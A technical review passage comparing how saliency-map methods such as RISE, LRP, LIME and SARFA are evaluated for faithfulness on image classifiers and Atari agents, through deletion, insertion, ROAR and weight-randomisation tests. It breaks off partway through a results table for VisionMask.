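Removing pixels produces images unlike those the network was trained on. The network's output may then fall because it has lost useful evidence or because it handles unfamiliar images badly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the second effect can be. When a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced with the average colour, a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 64%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so much of the original fall probably came from the unfamiliar input.

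Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a saliency map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked share of pixels. It then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy, which should fall sharply if the maps are good.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all the useless features had been removed. In a comparison on photographs, which did not include RISE, three basic gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking, but two ways of combining many noisy maps did much better.

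Retraining also has a drawback, because the test no longer measures the network that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is more a test of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose an agent judges its progress only from the remaining bricks, although the score display carries the same information. A map that highlights the bricks is faithful, but an agent retrained without the bricks could learn to read the score display instead. Its performance would hold up, and ROAR would score the map poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant inputs. They remove several different fractions of the pixels, so that a sharp drop in performance can show when the last copy of the information disappears.

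*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that ROAR also tends to favour blurry maps. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, sometimes only slightly. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a variant intended to reduce ROAR's distortions.

The shape of the removed area may explain this. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each image in the CUB-200 bird photographs, without using any knowledge of the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed individual pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. RISE's maps are smooth by construction, so they might gain an unfair advantage under ROAR.

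### Retraining an agent

An agent's training data depend on how it plays, which makes ROAR harder to apply. A Breakout agent that learns without seeing the ball will miss it more often and so train on different screens. If it scores lower, the missing pixels and the different training data both contribute.

The new agent would also need a saliency map for every frame it sees. RISE took five seconds per map with 3,000 masks on Atari frames. At that rate, computing the maps for a million decisions would take about 58 days on one graphics card.

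The replacement colour also matters when the agent is retrained, because a grey or noisy patch over the ball moves with the ball, and the agent could learn to follow the patch.

Imitation learning avoids some of these difficulties because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games, called demonstrations. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, combined RISE with ROAR for this setting. Their method, R2RISE, hides whole frames of the demonstrations instead of parts of the screen:

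1. Draw a random mask that removes some of the demonstration frames.
2. Train a new agent on the remaining frames.
3. Let it play 20 games with the screen fully visible, and average its returns (the total reward per game).
4. Repeat with other masks, and score each frame by the returns of the agents that trained on it.

The formula is that of RISE, with the average return R in place of the network's output:

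S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) Σᵢ R(πᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a demonstration frame, p is the probability that a mask keeps it, and πᵢ is the policy of the agent trained with mask Mᵢ. The result shows which frames were useful for learning, but not which pixels the finished agent uses to choose a move. Zheng and colleagues considered it unreasonable to apply a fixed mask to a live game frame by frame, and any deletion test during play faces the same difficulty.

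R2RISE was tested on the Atari games Breakout and BeamRider, with 20 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. In Breakout, the highest-scoring frames mostly showed the ball rebounding from bricks, walls or the paddle. Agents trained on the highest-ranked frames did better than agents trained on the same number of lowest-ranked frames. This held for every share of the data in BeamRider, and for shares up to 60% in Breakout.

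The scores of individual frames are much less certain. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 masks for each setting, and each mask had 2,000 cells of ten frames. If the masks hide half the frames, the formula for RISE's sampling noise gives each cell's score an error of about 10% of the average return. The ranking still contained some information, because frames that ranked highly for one learning algorithm also helped a very different algorithm more than randomly selected frames did.

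R2RISE takes a lot of computation because it trains a new agent for every mask. Using 100 masks for each combination of five random seeds and five removal levels means training 2,500 agents for each game and learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues accept that this is impractical for agents that take days to train.

### Grading RISE with its own operation

RISE and the deletion test both black out parts of the image and record the output. A method that builds its map this way may do well on deletion because the test repeats the method's own measurement. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which introduces another perturbation method, acknowledges that its good scores were to be expected for this reason. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* uses insertion instead of deletion because deletion is too similar to the way perturbation methods create their maps.

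Insertion only partly solves the problem. If it starts from a black screen, it soon reaches frames with about half the pixels visible, which closely resemble the frames that RISE averages over. A blurred or noisy starting image makes the test more independent of RISE.

RISE and the deletion test both directly address which pixels lower the output when they turn black. Their similarity is harmless if that is the question, but it matters when deletion scores are used to compare RISE with methods that work differently. Samek and colleagues argued that a test based on altered images gave no artificial advantage to the method they favoured, layer-wise relevance propagation, because that method passes the output back through the network's layers without altering the image.

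### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether deletion tests rank saliency methods consistently. They compared four methods, plus an edge detector, on one classifier and 10,000 small photographs. The edge detector highlights outlines in the image without using the network.

They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

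α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, and 0 means the orders agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, partly because the test consistently ranked the edge detector low. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37. A method's good average is therefore weak evidence that its map will be the best for the next image.

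The replacement colour also changed which method ranked first overall. A gradient-based method came first when Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came first when they used random colours. One reason is that replacing an outline's pixels with the average colour only changes its contrast, while random colours destroy the outline.

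Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector was among the best. This matters for insertion too, because an insertion curve is a least-important-first deletion curve read backwards if both use the same replacement. The edge detector did well because it gives low ranks to large areas of even colour, which can change without much effect on the classifier. Atari screens contain a lot of plain black background, so a map that only outlined every object might also score well. An edge detector would therefore be a useful baseline for agents, along with a random ranking.

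Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one dataset, so they present their results as an illustration that such scores can be unreliable. They recommend using several tests and repeating the consistency checks on one's own model. For an agent, this could mean reporting how often one method beats another on individual frames, as well as each method's average area under the curve.

### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

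*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026) used deletion to compare explanations of four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. To suit each network's architecture, it used Grad-CAM for three of them and a method that reads attention weights for the fourth, a vision transformer. The areas under the deletion curve ranged from 0.221 for the transformer to 0.544.

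Those areas come from different networks, so the differences might reflect the networks instead of the explanations, as with the "or" and "and" agents. RISE served as a control because it runs the same way on all four networks. Its areas ranged only from 0.091 to 0.130, so all four networks lost confidence quickly when the right pixels disappeared. The paper therefore attributes the earlier gap to the explanation methods.

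RISE's low areas under the deletion curve are weaker evidence that it is the best method than they seem, because its masks and the deletion test both set pixels to zero. On these wafer maps zero is the background value, much like black in an Atari game. The paper repeated the test with blur, but only for the architecture-specific methods. The transformer's area rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and a network that had come third moved into first place. These results don't show whether RISE would have kept its lead with blur.

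A second dataset, MVTec AD, contains colour photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts. RISE's areas on this dataset were between 0.656 and 0.938, and Grad-CAM clearly beat RISE on all three networks where Grad-CAM was used. Finer mask grids did not consistently help. RISE evidently does not always score well, even though it shares an operation with the test.

MVTec AD also includes labels for the pixels where each defect lies. The transformer's attention maps matched these labels better than any other method's maps, which made them the most plausible. However, they had the worst deletion area of the four architecture-specific explanations, so they were the least faithful of the four by this test. The paper concludes that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of network, explanation method and way of altering the image, and recommends reporting all three.

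## The methods applied to Breakout agents

Deletion curves usually record a network's output on single images. With a game-playing agent, a researcher can also black out the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest in every frame, let the agent play using the remaining pixels, and record its score. Helmboldt did this in Breakout with eight saliency methods, including RISE and two versions of LIME.

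Helmboldt condenses four earlier works, including Linus Nilsson's KTH thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), into a definition of a saliency map. Under this definition, the highlighted areas must have been decisive for the model's output, not just look plausible. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Gameplay*, a student project that applied LIME and SHAP to a Breakout agent, calls its explanations credible and insightful, which is a judgement of plausibility.

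### Two agents that differ in one training signal

Both of Helmboldt's agents are double DQNs. An ordinary DQN tends to overestimate its Q-values, partly because its training target uses the highest estimate for the next state, which is often too high. A double DQN keeps a second, older copy of the network. The current copy picks the best next action, and the older copy estimates that action's value.

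The agents have the same architecture and settings and differ only in how training treated a lost life. For the strong agent, the program marked each lost life as the end of an episode, so the training target for the move that lost the ball was just the reward, which was zero. For the weak agent, the target also included the estimated value of the next state, so losing a ball barely reduced the target. Both agents stopped improving after about 15 million training steps, the weak one at an average score of 38 and the strong one at 380.

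Helmboldt cropped the top of each frame, which removed the score display and the part of the field above the bricks. As a result, neither agent can use the score display, and the ball disappears from the input when it bounces above the bricks.

### Deletion while the agent plays

At each decision, the program goes through four steps:

1. The network receives the intact frame stack, and the saliency method maps the Q-value of the highest-rated action.
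2. The program turns the top-ranked share of the pixels black.
3. The network receives the reduced stack, and the agent plays whichever action now has the highest Q-value.
4. The game moves on, and the procedure starts again with the new intact frames.

Helmboldt ran one game for each combination of agent, method and share of pixels removed, up to about 10% of the frame. After each lost life, the program launched the next ball automatically so that the game would not stall if the missing pixels kept the agent from launching it.

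The score has an advantage over the Q-value because it falls only if the agent plays worse. However, it does not fall in proportion to the agent's mistakes. Suppose each returned ball knocks out one brick and the agent has five lives. An agent that misses 4.8% of balls hits 20 bricks per life, or 100 in all. If its miss rate roughly doubles to 10%, the total falls by more than half, to 45. If it misses half the balls, the total is 5.

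Helmboldt's criterion was the share of deleted pixels at which the score first fell to 5% of its usual level. The strong agent earned a clipped reward of 100 per game, or about 100 bricks, so its threshold was about five bricks. In 1,000 games of random moves, 99% earned a reward of five or less, so an agent that averages five still has some skill, although Helmboldt concludes that an agent with a reward of five is almost always no better than a random one. The same percentage marks a lower level of play for the weak agent, because 5% of its usual reward of 38 is 1.9, and a game with two bricks is already above that.

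### How many pixels it took

The table converts Helmboldt's percentages into pixel counts for an 84 by 84 frame (7,056 pixels). "Never" means the score stayed above the threshold throughout the tested range. The last column gives the point from which the strong agent's score stayed below the threshold, according to Helmboldt's descriptions of the curves.

| Method | Weak agent, first crossing | Strong agent, first crossing | Strong agent, settled below |
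|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% (21 pixels) | 0.5% (35) | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% (85) | 1.4% (99) | 4.6% |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% (99) | 1.5% (106) | 4%, apart from a few later peaks |
| LIME, Quickshift | Never | 1.4% (99) | About 4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% (113) | 2.4% (169) | 2.4%, apart from three points |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.0% (141) | 4.6% (325) | 8% |
| Grad-CAM | Never | 2.7% (191) | 2.7%, apart from small peaks |
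| SmoothGrad | Never | Never | Never |

The Quickshift and Felzenszwalb algorithms divide a frame into superpixels. SmoothGrad averages plain gradient maps over 50 noisy copies of the frame. Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarse. Guided Grad-CAM sharpens these maps by multiplying them by the plain gradients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, had the lowest thresholds. It starts with the chosen action's Q-value and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit k divides its relevance R among the units j that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

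Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε)) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k, zₖ is the total input to unit k, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. Helmboldt set all the activations at the first layer to 1, because otherwise a white pixel would automatically count for more than a black one.

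For the strong agent, deletion guided by LRP removed the whole ball in every frame, along with a few pixels of the paddle. Deletion guided by RISE removed a compact patch of bricks. The size of that patch partly reflects the method, because Helmboldt's mask cells were roughly eight to ten pixels wide, so the 99 top-ranked pixels of a RISE map cover about one cell. Such coarse masks could hardly single out the ball, even if the agent relied on nothing else.

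Helmboldt suggests that SmoothGrad failed the deletion test because the added noise puts bright specks into the empty area below the bricks, where normally only the ball appears, and the network responds to them. The averaged map then highlights empty background, which is already black, so deleting those pixels changes nothing. The test therefore shows that SmoothGrad's map did not find pixels the agent needs, but it cannot show whether the agent uses the fact that the area is empty.

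### One game for each point on the curve

SmoothGrad's failure also shows how noisy the scores are. Its deletions mostly blacked out pixels that were already black, though the ball occasionally disappeared, yet the weak agent's score ranged from 55% to 200% of its usual level. Grad-CAM removed only a strip at the top of the weak agent's screen, which Helmboldt considers irrelevant to the game, and the score ranged from 32% to 200% with no downward trend. Because scores can vary sixfold under apparently harmless deletions, a single game is weak evidence of the effect of any one deletion level.

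Using the first crossing as the criterion makes this worse. If, at some level of deletion, each game has a 10% chance of ending below the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten games does so is 65%. The reported percentages suggest steps of about a tenth of a point, so ten games cover one percentage point of deletion. A single unlucky game can make a map look much better than it is, and smaller steps make this more likely.

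RISE's rank on the strong agent depends heavily on the criterion. It ties for second when methods are ranked by where the score first crosses the threshold, but comes sixth of the seven methods that reached the threshold when they are ranked by where the curve settles. The score was only slightly above the threshold between 1.4% and 4.6% of pixels removed, so RISE did find pixels whose removal badly hurt the agent's play, but the evidence is too thin to rank it above plain gradients.

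On the weak agent, LRP's result is less secure than RISE's. LRP's score dipped below the threshold during a downward spike and otherwise moved between 0% and 35%. RISE's curve hovered around the threshold, peaked once at 3.4% deletion, and then stayed flat below the threshold until 8.7%. Helmboldt also notes that Guided Grad-CAM would never have reached the threshold on this agent if its curve had been smoothed.

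Computing time probably explains the use of single games. Perturbation methods took about 30 times as long as gradient-based ones. RISE uses 8,000 masks for each decision, so a game of 1,000 decisions needs eight million passes through the network, whereas LRP needs one forward pass per decision. Gradient-based maps took less than 1/24 of a second each, fast enough to keep up with an agent making fifteen decisions a second.

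It would have been better to play more games at fewer deletion levels. Twenty games at each of five levels take no more computing time than one game at each of a hundred. The games would need to start differently, for example with a random number of idle moves, so that the agent doesn't replay the same game.

### Comparing weak and strong agents

The strong agent's curves were generally smoother. Helmboldt suggests that the strong agent's weights are more finely tuned, which lets the saliency methods find the relevant pixels more consistently. That may be true, but the difference in the agents' usual scores would also produce some of the smoothness. A one-point brick is 2.6% of the weak agent's usual score and 0.26% of the strong agent's, so a lucky bounce moves the weak agent's curve ten times as far.

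Helmboldt also infers that the agent tracks the ball only at particular moments, because plain gradients deleted the ball in some frames and left it in others, making it flicker. The flicker could equally come from the saliency method, since LRP, applied to the same network, marked the ball in every frame of the strong agent's games.

A comparison of two finished agents cannot show when a skill appeared. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024) describes an earlier study that saved copies of a DQN during training to find out when it began to aim for the tunnel in Breakout. According to the paper, saving these copies takes a lot of memory, and researchers learn nothing about the agent's attention until training has finished.

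t-SNE can also follow an agent through training, but separate runs may arrange the same states differently. Technion's *Visualization of RL Agents’ Learning Process Using Prior-Based Modification Of t-SNE Algorithm* addresses this for Breakout agents of the actor-critic type. It adds two kinds of prior, or built-in preference, to t-SNE so that maps of the network's activations remain comparable from one stage to the next. The project used these maps to explore how agents learn to carve tunnels at the side of the wall and to avoid states in which they lose the game. The priors have a cost, since a preference for similar maps could also hide a real change in the network.

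### Bricks or ball

Helmboldt's main finding is that two groups of methods mark different parts of the screen as important. Methods that work backwards through the network mark the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks, while perturbation methods mark the bricks at the upper right. Removing either set of pixels ruined the agents' play, so Helmboldt considers both kinds of map correct and recommends using LRP and RISE together.

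The individual results do not fit this division neatly. RISE removed upper right bricks for the weak agent but middle right bricks for the strong one. For the strong agent, LIME with Quickshift removed a horizontal stripe of middle bricks, and LIME with Felzenszwalb removed stripes from the middle and upper rows. Grad-CAM's strip at the top of the weak agent's screen contained neither the ball nor the paddle.

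The ball's importance is easy to explain, because no player can reliably return a ball it cannot see. The agents also received frames without a ball in training, whenever the ball was above the wall, so such frames are not unusual inputs. LRP's map is therefore plausible and, as far as the test can show, faithful.

The effect of deleting the bricks is harder to explain. The strong agent's score fell to a twentieth of its usual level, although a person would play on as before with the ball and paddle still visible. Helmboldt concludes that the agents have important points of reference among the bricks and warns that even a successful agent may not work the way people expect.

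The same collapse could happen if the altered picture simply disrupted the network. RISE's patch follows the smooth contours of its map, so it can cut bricks in half, which never happens in the game. The program also computes a new map for every decision, so the patch can move and bricks can reappear. Helmboldt accepts a similar explanation for the weak agent's erratic scores under Grad-CAM, where small changes to seemingly irrelevant parts of the input may have made it play much better or worse. *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Lee, 2020) tested whether a DQN could choose sensible actions in a range of semantically different states and found that it generalized quite poorly.

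The strong agent's ordinary games also count against the idea of fixed landmarks. It knocks out about 100 bricks per game, so it must keep returning the ball long after large parts of the wall are gone. If it needed the bricks on the right to orient itself on the screen, its play should get much worse as soon as it destroyed them.

The agent might still depend on the bricks, though not in the way Helmboldt describes. The state of the wall shows how far the game has progressed, and in a deterministic game an agent can learn a routine for each stage. A painted hole would then trigger moves from a later stage, while the ball kept bouncing off bricks that the agent could not see.

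With LIME, removing Quickshift's stripe of middle bricks ruined the strong agent's play at 1.4% deletion, the same level as removing RISE's patch. Removing Felzenszwalb's stripes did not ruin it until 4.6%. The location of the missing bricks may therefore matter, but both LIME curves oscillated strongly, and with only one game per deletion level, the difference could be due to chance.

The deletion results also apply mainly to the opening of the game. An agent whose performance has fallen to the threshold hits about five bricks before it loses its last life, so nearly every frame shows an almost complete wall. The results do not establish whether the same bricks matter once half the wall has been cleared.

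Helmboldt's study has no random-deletion baseline. A randomly placed 10 by 10 square would cover any given spot on the screen only about 1.4% of the time, so it would rarely hide the ball. If such squares hurt the agent nearly as much as RISE's patch did, the damage would come from altering the screen, regardless of where.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* proposes treating a claim drawn from a saliency map as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the game's state. For the bricks, this means comparing a hole painted on the agent's input with a hole that exists in the game. The explanations predict different results:

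| Change | If the agent needs those particular bricks | If an unfamiliar picture disrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Paint out the bricks RISE marks | Play collapses | Play collapses |
| Paint out an equal area of other bricks | Play mostly holds up | Play collapses |
| Remove the marked bricks from the game itself | Play collapses | Play mostly holds up |

The last row is the decisive test. It removes whole bricks permanently, and the ball passes through the gap, so the image matches the game state. The test should measure the share of balls the agent returns rather than its score, because removing bricks also reduces the points available.

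An agent could fail on a wall that the rules allow because it never encountered that wall in practice. Lee's result suggests avoiding this by taking states from the agent's own games in which the marked bricks are already gone. If the agent returns the ball as reliably in those states as in others, it does not need the bricks as landmarks. If it returns the ball but chooses different moves from those it makes with the bricks present, it may be using the wall to tell which stage the game has reached.

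Two quicker checks can come first. One is to subtract the RISE map for the second-best action from the map for the chosen action. Helmboldt mapped only the chosen action's Q-value, which may depend on the bricks because they are the source of future reward. If the patch disappears from the difference map, RISE has identified what the agent's estimate of future reward depends on, and the collapse in play needs another explanation.

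The other check uses the activations that usually go into a t-SNE map. For each altered frame stack, a researcher can measure the distance from its activations to those of the nearest ordinary state, and compare it with the usual distance between ordinary states from different games. If frame stacks with painted holes lie much further away than those with real holes, that would support the view that the altered picture is unfamiliar to the network. The measurement should use the original activations because t-SNE can hide outliers on the map.

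## Do perturbation maps reflect what the agent computes?

Each data point in Helmboldt's deletion experiment came from a single game, and the experiment had no random ranking for comparison. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Tobias Huber, Benedikt Limmer and Elisabeth André, has a random baseline and a much larger sample. The researchers trained a DQN for each of four games and tested RISE, LIME, occlusion, SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues on 1,000 states per game. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) explains that they chose these games to cover both agents that make few mistakes and agents that make many, since DQNs play Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Pac-Man and Frostbite badly.

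The researchers checked whether each map changes when the agent's weights change, and whether the pixels it ranks highest raise the agent's output.

### Scrambling the agent's weights

The parameter-randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2018, replaces a model's weights with random numbers and tests whether the saliency map changes. Everything an agent has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what the agent learned. An edge detector would fail this check completely, because its output does not depend on the weights.

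For the Atari agents, the check had four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for the trained agent on one frame stack.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the layer before it as well, then the one before that, until all five layers are random. Compute a new map each time.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The researchers measured similarity in three ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels. Structural similarity compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The third measure compares histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each small block of the map. Pairs of random maps averaged below 0.04 on all three, so a high value indicates a real resemblance. The researchers also compared each new map with the negative of the original and kept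 the higher similarity, so a map that only swapped its signs did not count as changed.

RISE, occlusion and SARFA passed the test of whether their maps depend on the agent's weights. Their maps depended on the weights about as much as maps from the best gradient-based methods did in earlier tests on classifiers. The results for the blur method and LIME were less clear.

### Why the blur maps hardly changed

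Randomising the output layer had little effect on the blur maps, which is a serious fault because that layer determines which action gets the highest Q-value. To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made almost no difference. Measuring only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared changes in all the Q-values, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

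The researchers think that the original formula measures a general disturbance of the outputs instead of a change specific to one action. The algebra of the last layer supports this. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer's activations, and let wₐ be the output weights for action a. The Q-value of that action then changes by wₐ · Δh, and the blur score is

S = ½ Σₐ (wₐ · Δh)²

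If the output weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected score for K actions is ½Kσ²‖Δh‖², where Δh is the change that the perturbation causes in the hidden layer. Randomising the output layer does not affect Δh. With trained weights, the score also tends to be high where Δh is large, so the two maps look alike. The change in a single Q-value, wₐ · Δh, can be positive or negative depending on the weights, so randomising them rearranges a map of that change.

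Greydanus and colleagues summed over actions only in their maps of the actor, so the finding casts more doubt on their claims about how the agents choose moves than on their claims about how the agents value states. The finding is also compatible with their successful hint-pixel experiment, since an agent that relies on hint pixels should have hidden activations that respond strongly to them.

Randomising the agent changed LIME's maps as it should on two of the measures, but the maps stayed very similar on the measure that compares edges. This may be an artefact of LIME's superpixels, which depend only on the picture. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so randomising the agent changes the scores but not the borders between superpixels, which the measure detects. For the same reason, a sharp outline around an object in a LIME map is not evidence that the agent recognises the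 object's shape.

### What passing the check leaves open

The benchmark uses the check only to find methods that do not work at all. A map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. For example, RISE maps turned upside down would change just as much when the weights changed, but they would highlight the wrong parts of the screen.

Sampling noise can also affect the result for RISE. If the program draws new masks for every map, some of the change after randomisation would have occurred without it. If the program reuses the masks, the noise falls on the same cells each time and can make the maps look more alike. Comparing two maps of the unchanged agent made with different masks would be a useful control, but the paper does not report one.

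### RISE against a random map

The researchers used insertion to test whether the highlighted pixels matter. They started from a frame of all black or all random noise and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, in the order given by the map. At each step they recorded the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage, meaning its lead over the average Q-value. They divided each Q-value by its value on the intact frame so that a few high-value states would not dominate the average. They did not rescale the advantages.

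The table gives the mean area under the insertion curve for RISE, followed by the area for a random map. Higher is better. The preprint and journal versions of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* give the same figures.

| Game | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.01 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 0.85 | 0.21 / 0.06 | −0.01 / −0.22 |
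| Breakout | 3.39 / 2.13 | −0.97 / −2.21 | 0.29 / 0.07 | 0.85 / −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 2.40 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.35 / 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.89 / 0.56 | −0.39 / −1.10 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.89 |

Some areas are negative because some agents give strongly negative Q-values or advantages to a frame that is all black or pure noise. Scores are comparable only within one game and one column.

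RISE beat the random map in 14 of the 16 comparisons. In the main experiment, no other method beat it in more than 11, and SARFA did so in 8. RISE failed in the advantage tests with noise for Frostbite and Space Invaders, where none of the methods beat the random map.

Some of RISE's leads are small. In Frostbite, its Q-value score with noise was only 0.04 higher than the random map's, while the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 across states. Even if the 1,000 states were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.05. States from the same stream of play resemble one another, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

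### Why specialised methods beat RISE

RISE was rarely the best method in individual tests that used black. For the advantage in Pac-Man, it scored 0.21 and SARFA scored 1.70. Part of the gap arises because RISE mapped the Q-value, while SARFA explains the choice of action. The benchmark did not include a RISE map of the chosen action's lead over the alternatives, which would have been a fairer comparison.

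The other cause is how each method alters the frame. Occlusion and SARFA painted regions black in the main experiment, and did well when the insertion test also started from black. With noise, they often did worse than a random map. The researchers then ran occlusion with grey patches and SARFA with blur, and the pattern reversed:

| Map | Output measured | Pac-Man, black | Pac-Man, noise | Frostbite, black | Frostbite, noise |
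|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| RISE | Q-value | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| SARFA, black circles | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| RISE | Advantage | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Grey probably suits the noise test because the noise values are spread evenly between black and white, so their average is mid-grey. The result for blur surprised the researchers because blurring is meant to avoid depending on a particular colour.

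RISE also blackens pixels, but it was less sensitive to the choice between black and noise. Its masks are large and soft-edged, and each score averages over hundreds of them, so the agent's reactions to any one patch may largely cancel out. But RISE's cells were more than ten pixels wide, while occlusion's patches were two pixels wide, so RISE's maps show less detail.

The researchers say RISE comes closest to working for every variant of the test, but their additional results make this less certain. SARFA with blur beat the random map in all 16 comparisons. It also beat RISE in 8 of them, including six of the eight advantage tests, though RISE did better in six of the eight Q-value tests. An investigator who wants to explain a move might therefore prefer SARFA with blur, even without knowing which replacement is appropriate.

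According to the benchmark, none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general, and each shows something narrower. For instance, SARFA with black circles shows which objects in Pac-Man affect the agent's choice by their presence, and black occlusion shows which objects affect the agent's estimate of the state in the same way.

### High scores and the search for settings

A very high insertion score is not always a good sign. The researchers divided Q-values by the value on the intact frame, so an agent that valued every partly restored frame the same as the intact one would score 1. LIME with Felzenszwalb superpixels scored 7.48 on Breakout with black, which means the agent valued the partly restored frames at over seven times the intact frame on average. A few states with Q-values near zero could account for much of this, and the standard deviation was 9.6. But a map also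 scores higher if it restores pixels that raise the Q-value and leaves out those that lower it. Such a map shows which pixels raise the estimate, but not how the agent reached its estimate for the real screen.

The settings matter as well. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings across the five methods and scored each on ten states. They chose the ten by comparing 22 candidate sets with the full sample of 1,000 Pac-Man states. Scores on the best set put 28 versions of occlusion in nearly the same order as scores on the full sample, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value. They did not run this check on the other games, which may be one reason why Breakout departed from the general pattern, with LIME scoring best on most tests.

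The three-second limit per map, which applied to every method in the main experiment, probably hurt occlusion and SARFA more than RISE. The search scores fell from 6.76 to 2.33 for occlusion and from 7.03 to 1.46 for SARFA, but only from 3.21 to 2.66 for RISE. These scores appear to be standardised separately for each method, so they show how far each method fell relative to its own range of settings, not which method was better. With more computing time, the specialised methods might have beaten RISE by a wider margin.

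The search optimised the settings for the insertion test, which the final comparison also used. This is more defensible than adjusting the settings until the maps look sensible, which favours plausible maps over faithful ones. But the chosen settings are then suited to the test's faults as well, if it has any.

### Training a network to draw the masks

RISE and the other methods in the benchmark compute the map for each frame from scratch. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents VisionMask, which instead trains a second network to produce the maps. The researchers argue that methods that alter one feature at a time ignore how features work together. If the agent saw only the pixels that such a map highlights, it might not make the same move.

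Training works as follows:

1. The mask network receives a frame stack and outputs one mask for each action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
2. For each mask, the program makes two altered inputs. One keeps the highlighted pixels and replaces the rest with a background, and the other does the reverse.
3. The agent, whose weights stay fixed, processes both.
4. The program adjusts the mask network to reduce a loss based on the agent's outputs.

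The loss has three parts. Let a be the action the agent originally chose, and let zᵢⱼ be the agent's score for action j when it sees only the pixels highlighted for action i. Apart from a constant factor, the first part is

L(action) = −log[exp(zₐₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zₐⱼ)] − log[exp(zₐₐ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢₐ)]

The first term is small if the agent still prefers action a when it sees only the pixels highlighted for a. The second term is small if those pixels support action a more strongly than the pixels highlighted for other actions. The second part of the loss pushes the agent towards equal probabilities for all actions when it sees only the pixels outside a mask. The third part keeps the masks small, because a mask that showed the whole screen would otherwise give a low loss on the first two parts. Zuo and colleagues describe this third part as a limit on the maximum area, but their printed formula also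 penalises masks below that size.

VisionMask is model-agnostic in that it works with any agent that takes images as input. But training it requires the agent's weights, not just black-box access, because gradients pass back through the agent.

### VisionMask's scores

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the first-person shooter VizDoom and the driving simulator Highway-env. They collected between 9,693 and 19,925 states for each environment and kept a tenth of them for testing. The table gives the deletion area (lower is better) followed by the insertion area (higher is better), both as percentages and both based on the probability of the agent's chosen action.

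| Environment | VisionMask | RISE | LIME | Blur | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 20.4 / 67.6 | 18.9 / 38.0 | 27.0 / 30.2 | 56.4 / 20.2 | 55.6 / 21.4 |
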